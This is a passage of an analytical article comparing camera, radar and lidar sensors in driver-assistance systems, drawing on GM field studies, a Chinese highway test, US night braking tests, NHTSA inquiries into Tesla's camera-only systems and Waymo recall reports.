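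These raw figures are not adjusted for differences between drivers and vehicles. For example, older drivers might buy more of one model, and newer cars might have better brakes. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each system while holding other factors constant. They considered 13 factors, including the driver's age, alcohol, the speed limit, weather, lighting and the vehicle model. After this adjustment, the reduction was 45% for radar or fusion, 40% for camera braking and 20% for the camera warning.

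False detections can make a system look better under this method. A car that brakes hard for a phantom object may get hit from behind, and the method counts that crash toward its stand-in for distance driven, which lowers the ratio. Leslie and colleagues consider a similar problem, in which automatic braking stops a car faster than the driver behind expects. They argue that this hardly affects the results because automatic braking occurs only about once in 100,000 miles. However, that rate doesn't show how many of those events ended in a collision, and the study doesn't report which sensor set produces more false alarms.

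### How much difference radar made

Cars with radar or fusion braking have about 8% fewer crashes than cars with camera-only braking, a larger relative difference than the gap of five percentage points suggests. For every 100 crashes that cars without a system would have had, 60 remain with camera-only braking and 55 with radar or fusion.

The researchers repeated the analysis for crashes in which police recorded at least a suspected minor injury to anyone involved. Braking systems that used radar or fusion reduced these crashes by 58%, and camera-based systems reduced them by 55%. Out of every 100 such crashes, 42 would remain with radar or fusion and 45 with cameras, a difference of about 7%.

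Both versions were significantly better than no system, but the report doesn't test them against each other, and it gives the confidence intervals only as bars on charts. The raw counts allow a rough check. Dividing the radar ratio by the camera ratio gives 0.95. The standard error of that ratio's logarithm comes from the four counts:

√(1/2,074 + 1/6,205 + 1/4,981 + 1/14,122) ≈ 0.030

This gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.01. The interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the raw gap of 5% is not quite statistically significant. The adjusted gap of 8% might be significant, but only if the adjustment added little uncertainty, and adjusting for many factors usually adds some. Radar probably helped a little, but the study doesn't establish that it did.

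The evidence on injuries is weaker. The analysis included only 5,885 injury crashes across all the systems, and judging by the odds ratios, perhaps 200 of those involved cars with radar or fusion. The estimated advantage is 7%, but with so few cases, the true effect could plausibly be anything from 20% fewer injury crashes to 10% more.

Dividing the injury-crash figures by the figures for all striking crashes gives a measure of severity. With camera braking, injury crashes fell to 45% of the expected number and all striking crashes to 60%, so the share of crashes that injured someone fell by a quarter (0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75). With radar or fusion, the share fell by almost the same amount (0.42 / 0.55 = 0.76). Radar may have prevented some extra crashes, but by this measure it didn't make the remaining ones milder than camera braking did.

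Remaining crashes fell from 80 out of 100 with camera systems that only warn the driver to 60 with camera systems that also brake the car. This 25% drop is about three times the apparent effect of radar. The cars in the two groups differed in other ways too, but both systems relied on cameras. The car's response to a detection seems to have mattered more than which sensor made it.

### Other explanations for the gap

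The "radar or fusion" category pools cars that combine sensors with cars that brake on radar alone, so the benefit of combining sensors could be larger or smaller than 8%. None of the systems used lidar.

The camera version also worked only below 50 miles an hour. This may not explain its lower score, since the gap between the two versions did not vary significantly with the road's speed limit. Leslie and colleagues suggest this may be because rear-end crashes are more common on slower roads, where both versions work.

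Vehicle size made more difference. In sedans, camera braking did about as well as radar or fusion, with a reduction of around 47%. It did worse in larger vehicles, while radar and fusion results varied less by vehicle type. The researchers call the explanation unclear and leave this pattern out of their main estimates. If the pattern is real, the 8% may largely reflect how well GM's camera system worked in trucks and large SUVs.

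If the physics of the sensors explains radar's advantage, that advantage should be greatest in darkness, rain and fog. Weather and lighting were among the 13 factors, but neither changed the systems' benefit enough for the researchers to include the effect in the model. The sample may have been too small to detect such an effect, since it included only 2,074 striking crashes with radar or fusion across all conditions, and most driving is in good weather.

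### Newer field studies

In *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2017-2021*, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11.2 million vehicles. The table compares their results with those of the 2022 report and the earlier analysis that the 2022 report updated. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show how many fewer crashes remained with radar or fusion than with the camera.

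| Model years | All crashes: radar or fusion / camera | Injury crashes: radar or fusion / camera | Advantage, all crashes | Advantage, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2019 | 45% / 38% | 58% / 53% | 11% | 11% |
| 2013–2020 | 45% / 40% | 58% / 55% | 8% | 7% |
| 2017–2021 | 49% / 40% | 57% / 53% | 15% | 9% |

Radar or fusion performed better in all three studies, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the studies share many of the same vehicles and crashes, so they are far from independent. The earliest also used a broader definition of injury.

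The published summary of the latest study in GM's series, carried out by the Michigan institute UMTRI (2026), no longer gives separate figures for each sensor type. It reports that, for all types combined, emergency braking reduced rear-end injury crashes by 57% in about 12 million vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) is far larger and could probably settle the question, except that its data don't distinguish cameras alone from cameras with radar, a limitation it acknowledges. The study comes from a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, and covers 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers. It found that emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49.1% (confidence interval 48.5% to 49.7%). The estimate rests on 115,223 crashes in which an equipped car struck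 the vehicle ahead, over 50 times as many as GM's radar and fusion cars had in the 2022 study. That would be enough to measure a gap of five points precisely if the data identified the sensors.

The study does show that effectiveness can vary for reasons other than the sensor set. Braking reduced crashes by 45.5% in cars from 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023. The newer systems thus left about 11% fewer crashes than the older ones, a larger difference than radar's apparent advantage in the 2022 GM report. Better sensors and better software may both have contributed. The systems were also less effective in bad weather and on poor road surfaces, though this is only partly a perception problem, because a car needs more distance to stop on a wet road even if it detects the obstacle in time.

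In the PARTS data, emergency braking reduced crashes with suspected minor injuries by 57.0%, but those with serious or fatal injuries by only 41.8%. The partnership suggests that the worst crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems aren't designed to handle. Minor injuries make up nearly 90% of the injury crashes in its data. GM's injury category has the same threshold, so its figures of 58% and 55% probably also describe mostly minor injuries. They are very limited evidence of whether radar prevents deaths.

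### The Chinese road test

The GM cars had no lidar, but many Chinese cars have it. In July 2025 Dongchedi, a car information platform owned by ByteDance, published a test of driver-assistance systems that it had run with the state broadcaster CCTV. These systems steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. The test covered more than 20 brands, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025).

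Dongchedi closed a real highway and staged six hazards, which Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes:

- The car ahead suddenly changes lanes, revealing a stopped car.
- A temporary construction zone blocks the lane with little warning.
- At night, a construction zone forces a merge beside a parked truck that partly blocks the open lane.
- At night, an unlit car stands across two lanes, as if after a crash.
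- A car joins from a ramp and cuts across several lanes.
- A dummy boar runs across the road.

A second round on urban roads had nine scenarios involving hazards such as pedestrians and two-wheelers. The totals below come from ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025), and the Tesla scores come from iChongqing.

| | Highway | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 36 | 26 |
| Scenarios | 6 | 9 |
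| Runs | 183 | 233 |
| Runs passed | 44 (24%) | 103 (44%) |
| Tesla Model X | 5 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 9 |

Electrek's headline refers to 216 crashes, which is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios. But the cars made 183 highway runs and failed 139 of them.

Both Teslas used only cameras, and InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China's Toughest Test Yet* describes their win over lidar-equipped Chinese cars as surprising. The other cars passed 34 of 171 highway runs, or 20%. A car with a 20% chance of passing each run would have about a 1 in 600 chance of passing at least five of six. Tesla's highway lead is therefore unlikely to be luck, although this calculation assumes that the scenarios were equally hard and that conditions were the same for every car.

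Tesla's lead doesn't show that cameras are better than lidar. According to Electrek, some of the rivals also used only cameras, and they did worse than Tesla. A difference between two camera-only cars must come from something other than sensor type, such as software, training data, camera quality or brakes. Electrek points to Tesla's experience with driver assistance, which it has sold since 2014, and to the millions of miles of data from its fleet. These advantages could also explain its lead over the lidar cars.

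Some cars also failed after their sensors had detected the obstacle. The Model 3 recognised the boar but didn't slow down enough. Xiaomi's SU7 indicated that it was braking for the stopped car, let up for a few moments, then braked again and hit it. Many other cars tried to swerve before they braked, even with traffic beside them, which left them too little time to stop. A pass/fail score doesn't distinguish these failures from missed detections.

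The Leapmotor C10 drove into the back of a truck at night even though it has lidar. Darkness doesn't affect lidar, and the back of a truck is a large target, so the sensor probably received usable echoes. If so, the fault lay in the software that interpreted them or in the decision about how to respond. A second sensor doesn't guarantee that the system will use its data, as the fused detectors that ignored good camera data also showed.

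Lidar showed no clear advantage even in the night scenarios, which should have favoured it. However, Dongchedi ran none of the highway tests in heavy rain or fog, so the results do not cover bad weather.

### One run per hazard

Dongchedi gave each car only one attempt at each scenario it faced, as iChongqing notes, so the test can't distinguish a repeatable error from an isolated one. According to Electrek, the two Teslas had the same system, yet the Model X drove into the construction zone that the Model 3 handled and avoided the boar that the Model 3 hit. They may have been running different software versions, or the same software may have responded differently to small changes in timing or position. Ten runs per car would have helped separate these possibilities.

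Results varied within other brands as well. Aito's top model, the M9, has the brand's most sophisticated system and passed three of six highway scenarios. The M8 passed one of six and the cheaper M7 two of five. However, the M9 failed the parked-truck test at night, while the M7 passed it. Each car ran the test only once, so the difference could be due to a real weakness in the M9 or to chance.

Not every car faced every hazard, either. A Mercedes C-Class lost its radar sensor when it hit the boar and could not continue. For some of the harder tests, including the aggressive merge, Dongchedi used only the best-performing car from each brand. The overall pass rate therefore combines results from different groups of cars.

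ChinaEVHome reports further objections from critics. Dongchedi did not test every model at the same speed and following distance, and a car travelling faster or closer to the one ahead has less time to react. Some bloggers suspected that people had intervened in certain runs, and others thought the scenarios too extreme to represent normal driving. The last complaint matters least here, since a backup sensor ought to be most useful in rare hazards. The unequal speeds and distances matter more because they could change which car passed.

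### Emergency braking at night

Braking tests on a closed track can hold speed and distance constant. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested how well eight small SUVs from eight manufacturers braked for a pedestrian in complete darkness. The cars ranged from a 2019 Subaru Forester to a 2022 Volkswagen Taos. Some used one camera, some a dual camera, some a camera with radar, and at least one used radar alone. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* reports that some systems worked much better than others, but no type of technology consistently performed best.

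This is a little surprising for radar, which doesn't need light. But pedestrians are harder for radar to detect than cars are, and the software still has to classify the echo as a person. With eight cars and four sensor arrangements, there are also only about two cars per arrangement, too few to separate the effect of the sensors from the quality of each maker's software.

Automatic braking for pedestrians has a problem at night, whichever sensors a car has. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, cite earlier research in which it reduced police-reported pedestrian crashes by day but not at night. They tested three 2023 SUVs, each approaching a mannequin crossing the road at 40 kilometres an hour, and varied the mannequin's clothing and the road lighting. These tests can show the conditions in which a particular car fails,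 but three cars are too few to compare types of sensor.

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, found that cars avoided the pedestrian dummy in 60% of night tests, compared with none in similar tests in 2019. Results differed widely between models. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing at night, some cars avoided it more often, but at least one stopped detecting it altogether. If that failure is repeatable, cars of that model could regularly miss road workers in the same kind of vest. AAA's main findings compare years and models rather than sensor types, so they don't show whether radar would have prevented the failure.

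The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, recently added pass/fail driver-assistance tests to its consumer ratings. The first model to pass was a 2026 Tesla Model Y, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. Tesla had stopped fitting radar several years earlier, so the result is evidence that a car can meet the standard with cameras alone. But a pass/fail result doesn't show by how much the car passed, and the Model Y passing first doesn't show that cars with more sensors would fail.

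## Tesla after it removed radar

In May 2021, Tesla began building the Model 3 and Model Y for North America without the forward-facing radar that earlier ones had, and in 2022 it dropped radar from the Model S and Model X. Its driver-assistance systems then relied on cameras alone. Autopilot is the basic system, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles city streets, though the driver still has to supervise it. GM sold camera and radar versions of its braking system in the same years, whereas Tesla changed its whole range, so Tesla's cars from before the change might serve as a comparison for its later ones.

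Tesla's removal of radar resembles a natural experiment, in which researchers compare a group affected by a change they didn't control with a group that wasn't affected, much as if they had assigned the groups themselves. Two US investigations cover the years that followed. One concerned cars that braked when nothing was in their way, and the other concerns cars that crashed when glare, fog or dust blinded their cameras.

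### Flaws in the experiment

Tesla changed its software at the same time as its sensors. Radar had directly measured the distance and speed of the car ahead, which the camera software now had to estimate. Tesla limited some Autopilot features during the transition. It also introduced a system for detecting when the cameras' view is impaired, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). If errors became more or less common after May 2021, any of these changes could be the reason.

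For a while, Teslas with and without radar shared the same roads, which could have made a fair comparison possible. But Electrek reports that Tesla soon began disabling the radar in cars it had already sold, so the comparison group also disappeared. A 2020 Model 3 might still have a radar that its software no longer used.

Disabling the radar created a better experiment, since the same car and driver could be compared before and after the update. Tesla would have the data for this, but outsiders mostly have testimony. In interviews relayed by Electrek, former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts described an increase in crashes and near misses after the removal. Test drivers are well placed to notice a change, but their accounts don't include a crash rate, and people who agree to talk to a journalist about a problem aren't a random sample.

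Complaints to the regulator are more numerous, but they don't give a rate either. Their number depends on how many cars are on the road, how much people drive them with the system engaged, and how likely owners are to complain, which can change quickly after a news story.

### Tesla's case against radar

In April 2021 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, asked on Twitter, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He answered that vision is much more precise, so improving it is better than combining it with radar (CleanTechnica, *Elon Musk Shares A Bit More Detail About Tesla FSD's Pure Vision*, 2021). According to Teslarati, he added that radar would have to improve the signal-to-noise ratio meaningfully to justify the complexity of integrating it.

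The radar in ordinary cars had a serious weakness. According to InsideEVs, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said that radar has poor vertical resolution and can give false readings at overpasses and manhole covers. The beam formula from the first section shows why. An antenna 4 centimetres tall, at a wavelength of 4 millimetres, produces a beam about 10 metres high at a distance of 100 metres. If the radar points straight ahead, the beam reaches from the road surface to about five metres up, which is roughly the height of the underside of a highway bridge. Measuring speed doesn't help tell a bridge from a stopped car, because both approach at the speed of the car carrying the radar.

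Before Tesla removed radar, owners were already complaining of "phantom braking", in which the car slowed abruptly under a bridge, according to NDTV's *Tesla Drops Radar; Is Autopilot System Safe?*.

Tesla's engineers showed two more examples in 2021. In the first, the radar repeatedly lost track of the car ahead under hard braking and had to detect it again. In the second, a Tesla approached a stationary vehicle. The older software, which combined radar and cameras, detected the vehicle about 110 metres away, while the camera-only software began slowing at about 180 metres. At 108 kilometres an hour (30 metres a second), stopping within 110 metres requires fairly hard braking of 4.1 metres per second squared, compared with 2.5 for stopping within 180 metres. However, Tesla chose these examples, and the camera-only software was also newer, so some of the improvement may have come from changes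 unrelated to radar.

The usual reply to Musk is that fusion doesn't have to choose one sensor. The AI entrepreneur Amir Husain, whom Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) quotes, says that combining sensors gives a better estimate than any of them could give alone. For ordinary measurement noise this is a standard result. If two sensors have independent errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the software weights each measurement by 1/σ², the error of the combined estimate is

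σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a camera measures the distance to a car with a typical error of 3 metres, and a radar measures it with a typical error of 1 metre. The combined error is 0.95 metres, slightly smaller than the radar's alone. The formula never gives a combined error larger than the better sensor's.

But this assumes that the software has an accurate estimate of each sensor's error. Suppose the radar's error is really 10 metres in some situation, but the software still uses 1 metre. It then gives the radar 90% of the weight, and the combined error rises to about 9 metres, three times that of the camera alone. So Musk is right that adding a sensor can make an estimate worse, which happens when the software gives that sensor too much weight.

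False echoes are a harder problem because "a stopped car 60 metres ahead" and "an empty road" can't be sensibly averaged. Suppose that for every stopped vehicle in its lane, a car passes 1,000 bridges, signs and manhole covers that produce a convincing radar echo. If it brakes for every echo, it brakes unnecessarily 1,000 times for each time it needs to. If it brakes only when the camera also detects an obstacle, most of the false braking stops, but the radar can no longer make up for the camera missing a stopped vehicle. This could be one reason radar didn't prevent the fatal crashes into white trailers in 2016 and 2019.

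The best argument for Tesla's decision to remove radar is that a weak radar either causes false braking or the system overrides it whenever it matters, so a company might do better to focus on one good modality. Tesla's win in the Dongchedi road test, against many cars with lidar, fits that view.

The argument has two gaps. First, software can use radar as evidence without letting it override the cameras. For example, the car might normally brake when the camera network gives a 95% probability of an obstacle, but at 70% if there is also a radar echo from the same place. Second, false echoes from bridges are a problem only when detecting stationary objects. A bridge doesn't move, so an echo from something travelling at 80 kilometres an hour in the same lane almost certainly comes from a vehicle. Even a cheap radar therefore provides good evidence of moving traffic, including when glare fills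 the camera image.

Musk has also argued, correctly, that cameras deliver several orders of magnitude more bits per second than radar or lidar, but bit rate doesn't measure useful information. A camera pointed into a low sun delivers as many pixels as usual, but most of them are white and carry little information.

### Musk's private view of better radar

In May 2021, as Tesla was removing radar, Musk told Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, in private messages that pure vision would be safer than vision with radar, because vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. But according to Lambert, Musk also wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", and that no such radar existed. Lambert pointed him to existing high-resolution radars, and says Musk didn't reply to that part.

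The two statements are compatible. A radar with fine vertical resolution can tell a bridge from a stopped car, so most of the case against the old radar doesn't apply to it. In 2021, therefore, Musk was objecting to the quality of the available radar rather than to sensor diversity itself.

He made broader claims in August 2025, writing that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention" and that this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Lambert points out that Waymo had been testing driverless cars on freeways for years with employees as passengers. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, defended using lidar and radar that month. Mathews (2025) reports in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* that the company considers its mix of lasers and radars the safest way to run a robotaxi service at scale, at least for now.

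Tesla eventually built a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars. According to TeslaMagz, Musk said that it "just can't compare to passive optical (cameras), so we turned it off". He may have sincerely changed his mind because of tests, but this statement compares radar with cameras, whereas in 2021 he had agreed that cameras with radar are better than cameras alone. A radar that is much worse than a camera overall can still be valuable for the few seconds when the camera is blinded.

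### Unexpected braking after the change

Complaints of phantom braking rose after Tesla removed radar, which suggests that radar was not the main cause. On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Owners reported that their cars braked on highways without warning, often repeatedly in a single drive, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022).

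NHTSA's inquiry lasted more than four years. Its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars, more than when the inquiry opened, because Tesla kept building the 2022 models. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints and Tesla received 25,731. Without duplicates, the total was 25,900, or about one complaint for every 27 cars. None of the complaints involved a crash or an injury.

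In a typical complaint, a car on a highway slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour over one to three seconds, with nothing in its lane to explain it. Many drivers mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The cars didn't stop completely or leave their lane. The inquiry concerned the cruise-control functions of Autopilot and FSD, not automatic emergency braking, a separate system that sounds a warning when it brakes.

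NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, but this doesn't separate the effect of removing radar from that of the new software. The reported trigger also changed, from bridges and manhole covers, where Karpathy had blamed radar for false readings, to shadows on sunny roads. Shadows produce no radar echo, so the new false detections probably came from the cameras, and Tesla seems to have replaced one repeatable error with another.

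The number of complaints to NHTSA grew as follows:

| Date | Complaints so far |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 |
| 16 February 2022 | 354 |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 |

The February figure comes from the opening document, but the closing document gives 314 for the same day. The May figure comes from a letter in which NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for data.

Complaints more than doubled in the 11 weeks after the inquiry opened, but the cars are unlikely to have become twice as bad in that time. NHTSA noted that complaints tended to coincide with publicity, including a 2021 recall, the opening of the inquiry and news stories about it. NHTSA received only 424 more complaints in the four years after May 2022.

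In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at reducing unexpected braking. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported on 2 July that NHTSA had closed the inquiry in a document dated 29 June. The regulator said it closed the case because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, and added that this was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

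The low hazard depends partly on the driver behind. If a car loses 15 miles an hour over two seconds, the gap to a following car shrinks by about 7 metres, then by another 7 metres every second until one of the drivers reacts. At 70 miles an hour, a driver following two seconds behind has a gap of 63 metres and will barely notice. A tailgater half a second behind has 16 metres, and would hit the car after about three and a half seconds if neither driver responded. There were nearly 26,000 complaints and no known collisions, so most drivers evidently reacted in time or had enough room.

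A car that stops completely in a traffic lane is much more dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from its reports. The cars may have stopped because of a false detection or for another reason, such as a driver who no longer responded to warnings.

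### What the software fix supports

The Model 3 and Model Y cars in the braking inquiry received new software but no new sensors, and reports of phantom braking almost disappeared. This supports part of Tesla's view. If better software fixed the problem, Tesla could stop phantom braking using cameras alone, without bringing back radar.

The evidence that the updates caused the fall in reported incidents is weaker than it looks. Many of the complaints came in after both updates, during the surge of publicity, so there was no clear drop in the following weeks. Some owners may have learned to keep a foot near the accelerator, stopped using the system or stopped complaining. NHTSA doesn't say how many miles owners drove with the system. Still, a fall to three incidents in half a year is so large that fading interest probably doesn't fully explain it.

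How Tesla reduced the false braking matters because one way of doing so also makes the car ignore real vehicles. The car brakes when the detector's confidence in an obstacle reaches a threshold. Suppose shadows score between 0.3 and 0.6, and real vehicles in poor light score between 0.5 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the car brakes for some shadows and every vehicle. Raising the threshold to 0.6 stops the false braking, but the car then ignores vehicles that score between 0.5 and 0.6. Better training could instead separate the two groups' scores, so that the car stops braking for shadows and still brakes for every vehicle. Complaints would stop in either case, so outsiders couldn't use them to tell which method Tesla chose.

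In its other inquiry, NHTSA is now asking Tesla about this trade-off. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and for any resulting change in missed detections. The two updates of early 2022 are too old for this request, but the same question should be asked about them, and the closing document on phantom braking doesn't address it.

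A second sensor could also have filtered out the shadows. A car that requires some confirmation from both radar and camera before braking hard could avoid braking for shadows, which mislead the camera, and for bridges, which mislead the radar. However, it would miss an obstacle whenever either sensor missed it. The software fix shows that Tesla could manage without radar here, but not that removing radar helped.

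### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Missed detections have led to fewer reports but worse outcomes. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry, PE24031, after four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions that reduced visibility.

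On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, including every Tesla model equipped with FSD since 2016, and nine crashes in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related.

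| | Unexpected braking | Reduced visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of error | False detection | Missed detection |
| Reported conditions | Often sun and shadows | Glare, fog, dust |
| Cars covered | 695,000 | 3,203,754 |
| Reports | 25,900 | 9 |
| Crashes | 0 | 9 |
| Deaths | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome | Closed, June 2026 | Open |

The table can't show which error is more frequent, because anyone could complain about phantom braking, but the second inquiry counts only crashes. It would leave out a car that failed to detect a truck in fog if the driver braked in time. The nine crashes may also be an undercount, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. There is also no crash rate for human drivers in the same glare and fog to compare with. The difference in severity is clearer, since thousands of false detections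 caused no known injury, while the nine crashes involving missed detections included a death.

Glare, fog and dust produce common-cause failures in cameras. They affect light before it reaches the lens or as it enters, so two cameras pointing the same way are impaired together, and adding more wouldn't help much. NHTSA's definition excludes conditions the car can deal with itself, such as ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can handle.

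Radar would probably have helped in some of these crashes, since glare doesn't affect it and it works better than a camera in fog and dust. In the crashes that NHTSA added after reviewing Tesla's answers, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Even a simple radar is best at detecting large, moving metal objects such as vehicles, but the old radar might have had the same trouble with a stationary vehicle as with bridges. Pedestrians are also harder for radar to detect, so it is less clear that radar would have prevented the fatal crash.

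This argument rests on physics because there is no control group of radar-equipped Teslas in the same conditions. NHTSA also doesn't have to decide in its inquiry whether Tesla should have kept radar. In 2024 the agency described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. Since March 2026 it has defined the alleged defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect that visibility is poor and to warn the driver. Tesla could in principle fix that defect and still use only cameras.

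### Noticing that the cameras can't see

To deal with poor visibility, Tesla uses degradation detection, which checks the camera images for signs that something is blocking or washing out the view. In its letter, NHTSA divides this process into three delays: from when the obstruction first comes into view to when the system detects it, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to when the system disengages.

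These delays matter because the driver still needs time to react and brake after them. At 108 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes two seconds to react travels 60 metres before braking, and the car needs another 56 metres to stop. The alert therefore has to come about four seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. If it comes only one second before, the car hits the obstacle before the driver touches the brake.

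NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's system either failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The drivers may not have known that FSD's cameras were impaired, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

Judging visibility from the camera's own images is difficult. An area of uniform grey could be fog or an empty concrete road, and a bright patch could be glare or the side of a white truck. When a vehicle disappears from the image, the software has to determine whether it has gone or is hidden. Radar provides an independent check. If the radar tracks a vehicle 50 metres ahead and the camera network shows no vehicle there, one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before its software identifies which. Disagreement between sensors, which Musk treats as a source of risk, can also be the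 first warning that one of them has failed. Tesla removed radar, which could have provided that warning, just as it introduced its degradation detection.

Tesla has since updated the system's degradation detection. It began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted the required report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

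By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA doesn't give the reasoning behind this figure. One likely reason it isn't higher is that an earlier warning helps only if the problem is visible early enough. A fog bank may be recognisable from a distance, but a car that comes over a hill into a low sun can lose its view almost at once. The update may also recognise only some kinds of obstruction. Even for the three crashes, Tesla says only that the update "may have affected" them, since the driver would still have had to respond. Nine crashes are too few to estimate how well the update works in general. If they were a random sample, the true share of crashes it might affect could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

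Tesla described a more ambitious fix on an earnings call in April 2025. NHTSA's 2026 document closing PE24031 reports the company's claim that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the performance loss caused by glare. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. Processing discards detail in very bright and very dark areas, so using the raw measurements could recover objects that are faint but still present in the data. It can't recover anything from fully saturated pixels, and it would help much less in thick fog or dust, where light from the object scatters before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and for its view on whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

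A degradation detector can raise false alarms, just like an obstacle detector, and drivers learn to ignore a system that warns them constantly. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. This may have made frequent warnings less annoying, but a silent yellow message is also easier to miss. NHTSA has asked for the studies behind the change, the number of correct and false alarms from two versions of the detection software, and the number of fog, glare and dust scenes in the training data.

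### The "Radar Saves Us" document

NHTSA sent its letter on 2 July 2026, the day it announced the end of the phantom braking inquiry. The fourth of the letter's 24 requests concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had handed over during the first phase of the visibility inquiry. NHTSA calls the document particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to what Tesla understood about the limitations of a camera-only system. The agency asks for the emails and meeting notes about the document, the test records behind it, and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes.

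The contents of Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document aren't public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches things that cameras miss. The document's title and NHTSA's description of it also suggest this. But the analysis could simply list times when radar prevented a crash, which would show that the sensor was sometimes useful, as few people doubt. To show that removing radar made the cars less safe overall, Tesla would also have to count the times it caused false braking, and compare the harm from those with the harm radar prevented. Regulators may instead care about whether Tesla knew of a weakness and what it did about it.

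Two of NHTSA's other requests could do more to fix the problems with the natural experiment. In one, NHTSA asked Tesla for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between versions of the system. In the other, it asked for the miles Tesla's cars have driven each month since July 2024 in each mode, including FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. NHTSA could use the mileage to calculate crash rates instead of counting crashes, but mileage from 2024 onwards is too recent to compare radar with cameras.

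Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. A week before the deadline, the company asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, saying it needed time to find and compile the material. The eight included the request about "Radar Saves Us" and the one about tests before and after the change. NHTSA agreed the next day and moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

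The inquiry appeared still to be open on 5 December 2026, when an AI-generated Chinese commentary, 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), described it as ongoing. NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On that schedule, the agency would decide by about September 2027.

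## Waymo's recalls for repeated errors

Waymo's robotaxis have lidar as well as the radar that Tesla removed, but they also repeat errors. The best record of these errors is Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA, which describe each defect and its remedy. They are called Part 573 reports after the regulation that requires them. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, and in five of the eight recalls below, it had finished the update before it filed the report.

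| Reported | Error | Cause | Cars | Known events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Hit a pickup under tow | Motion wrongly predicted | 444 | 2 collisions |
| June 2024 | Hit a utility pole | Sensed, but given too little weight | 672 | 1 collision |
| May 2025 | Hit gates and chains | Not sensed properly, or handled wrongly | 1,212 | 16 collisions |
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | Seen correctly, handled wrongly | 3,067 | 12 citations |
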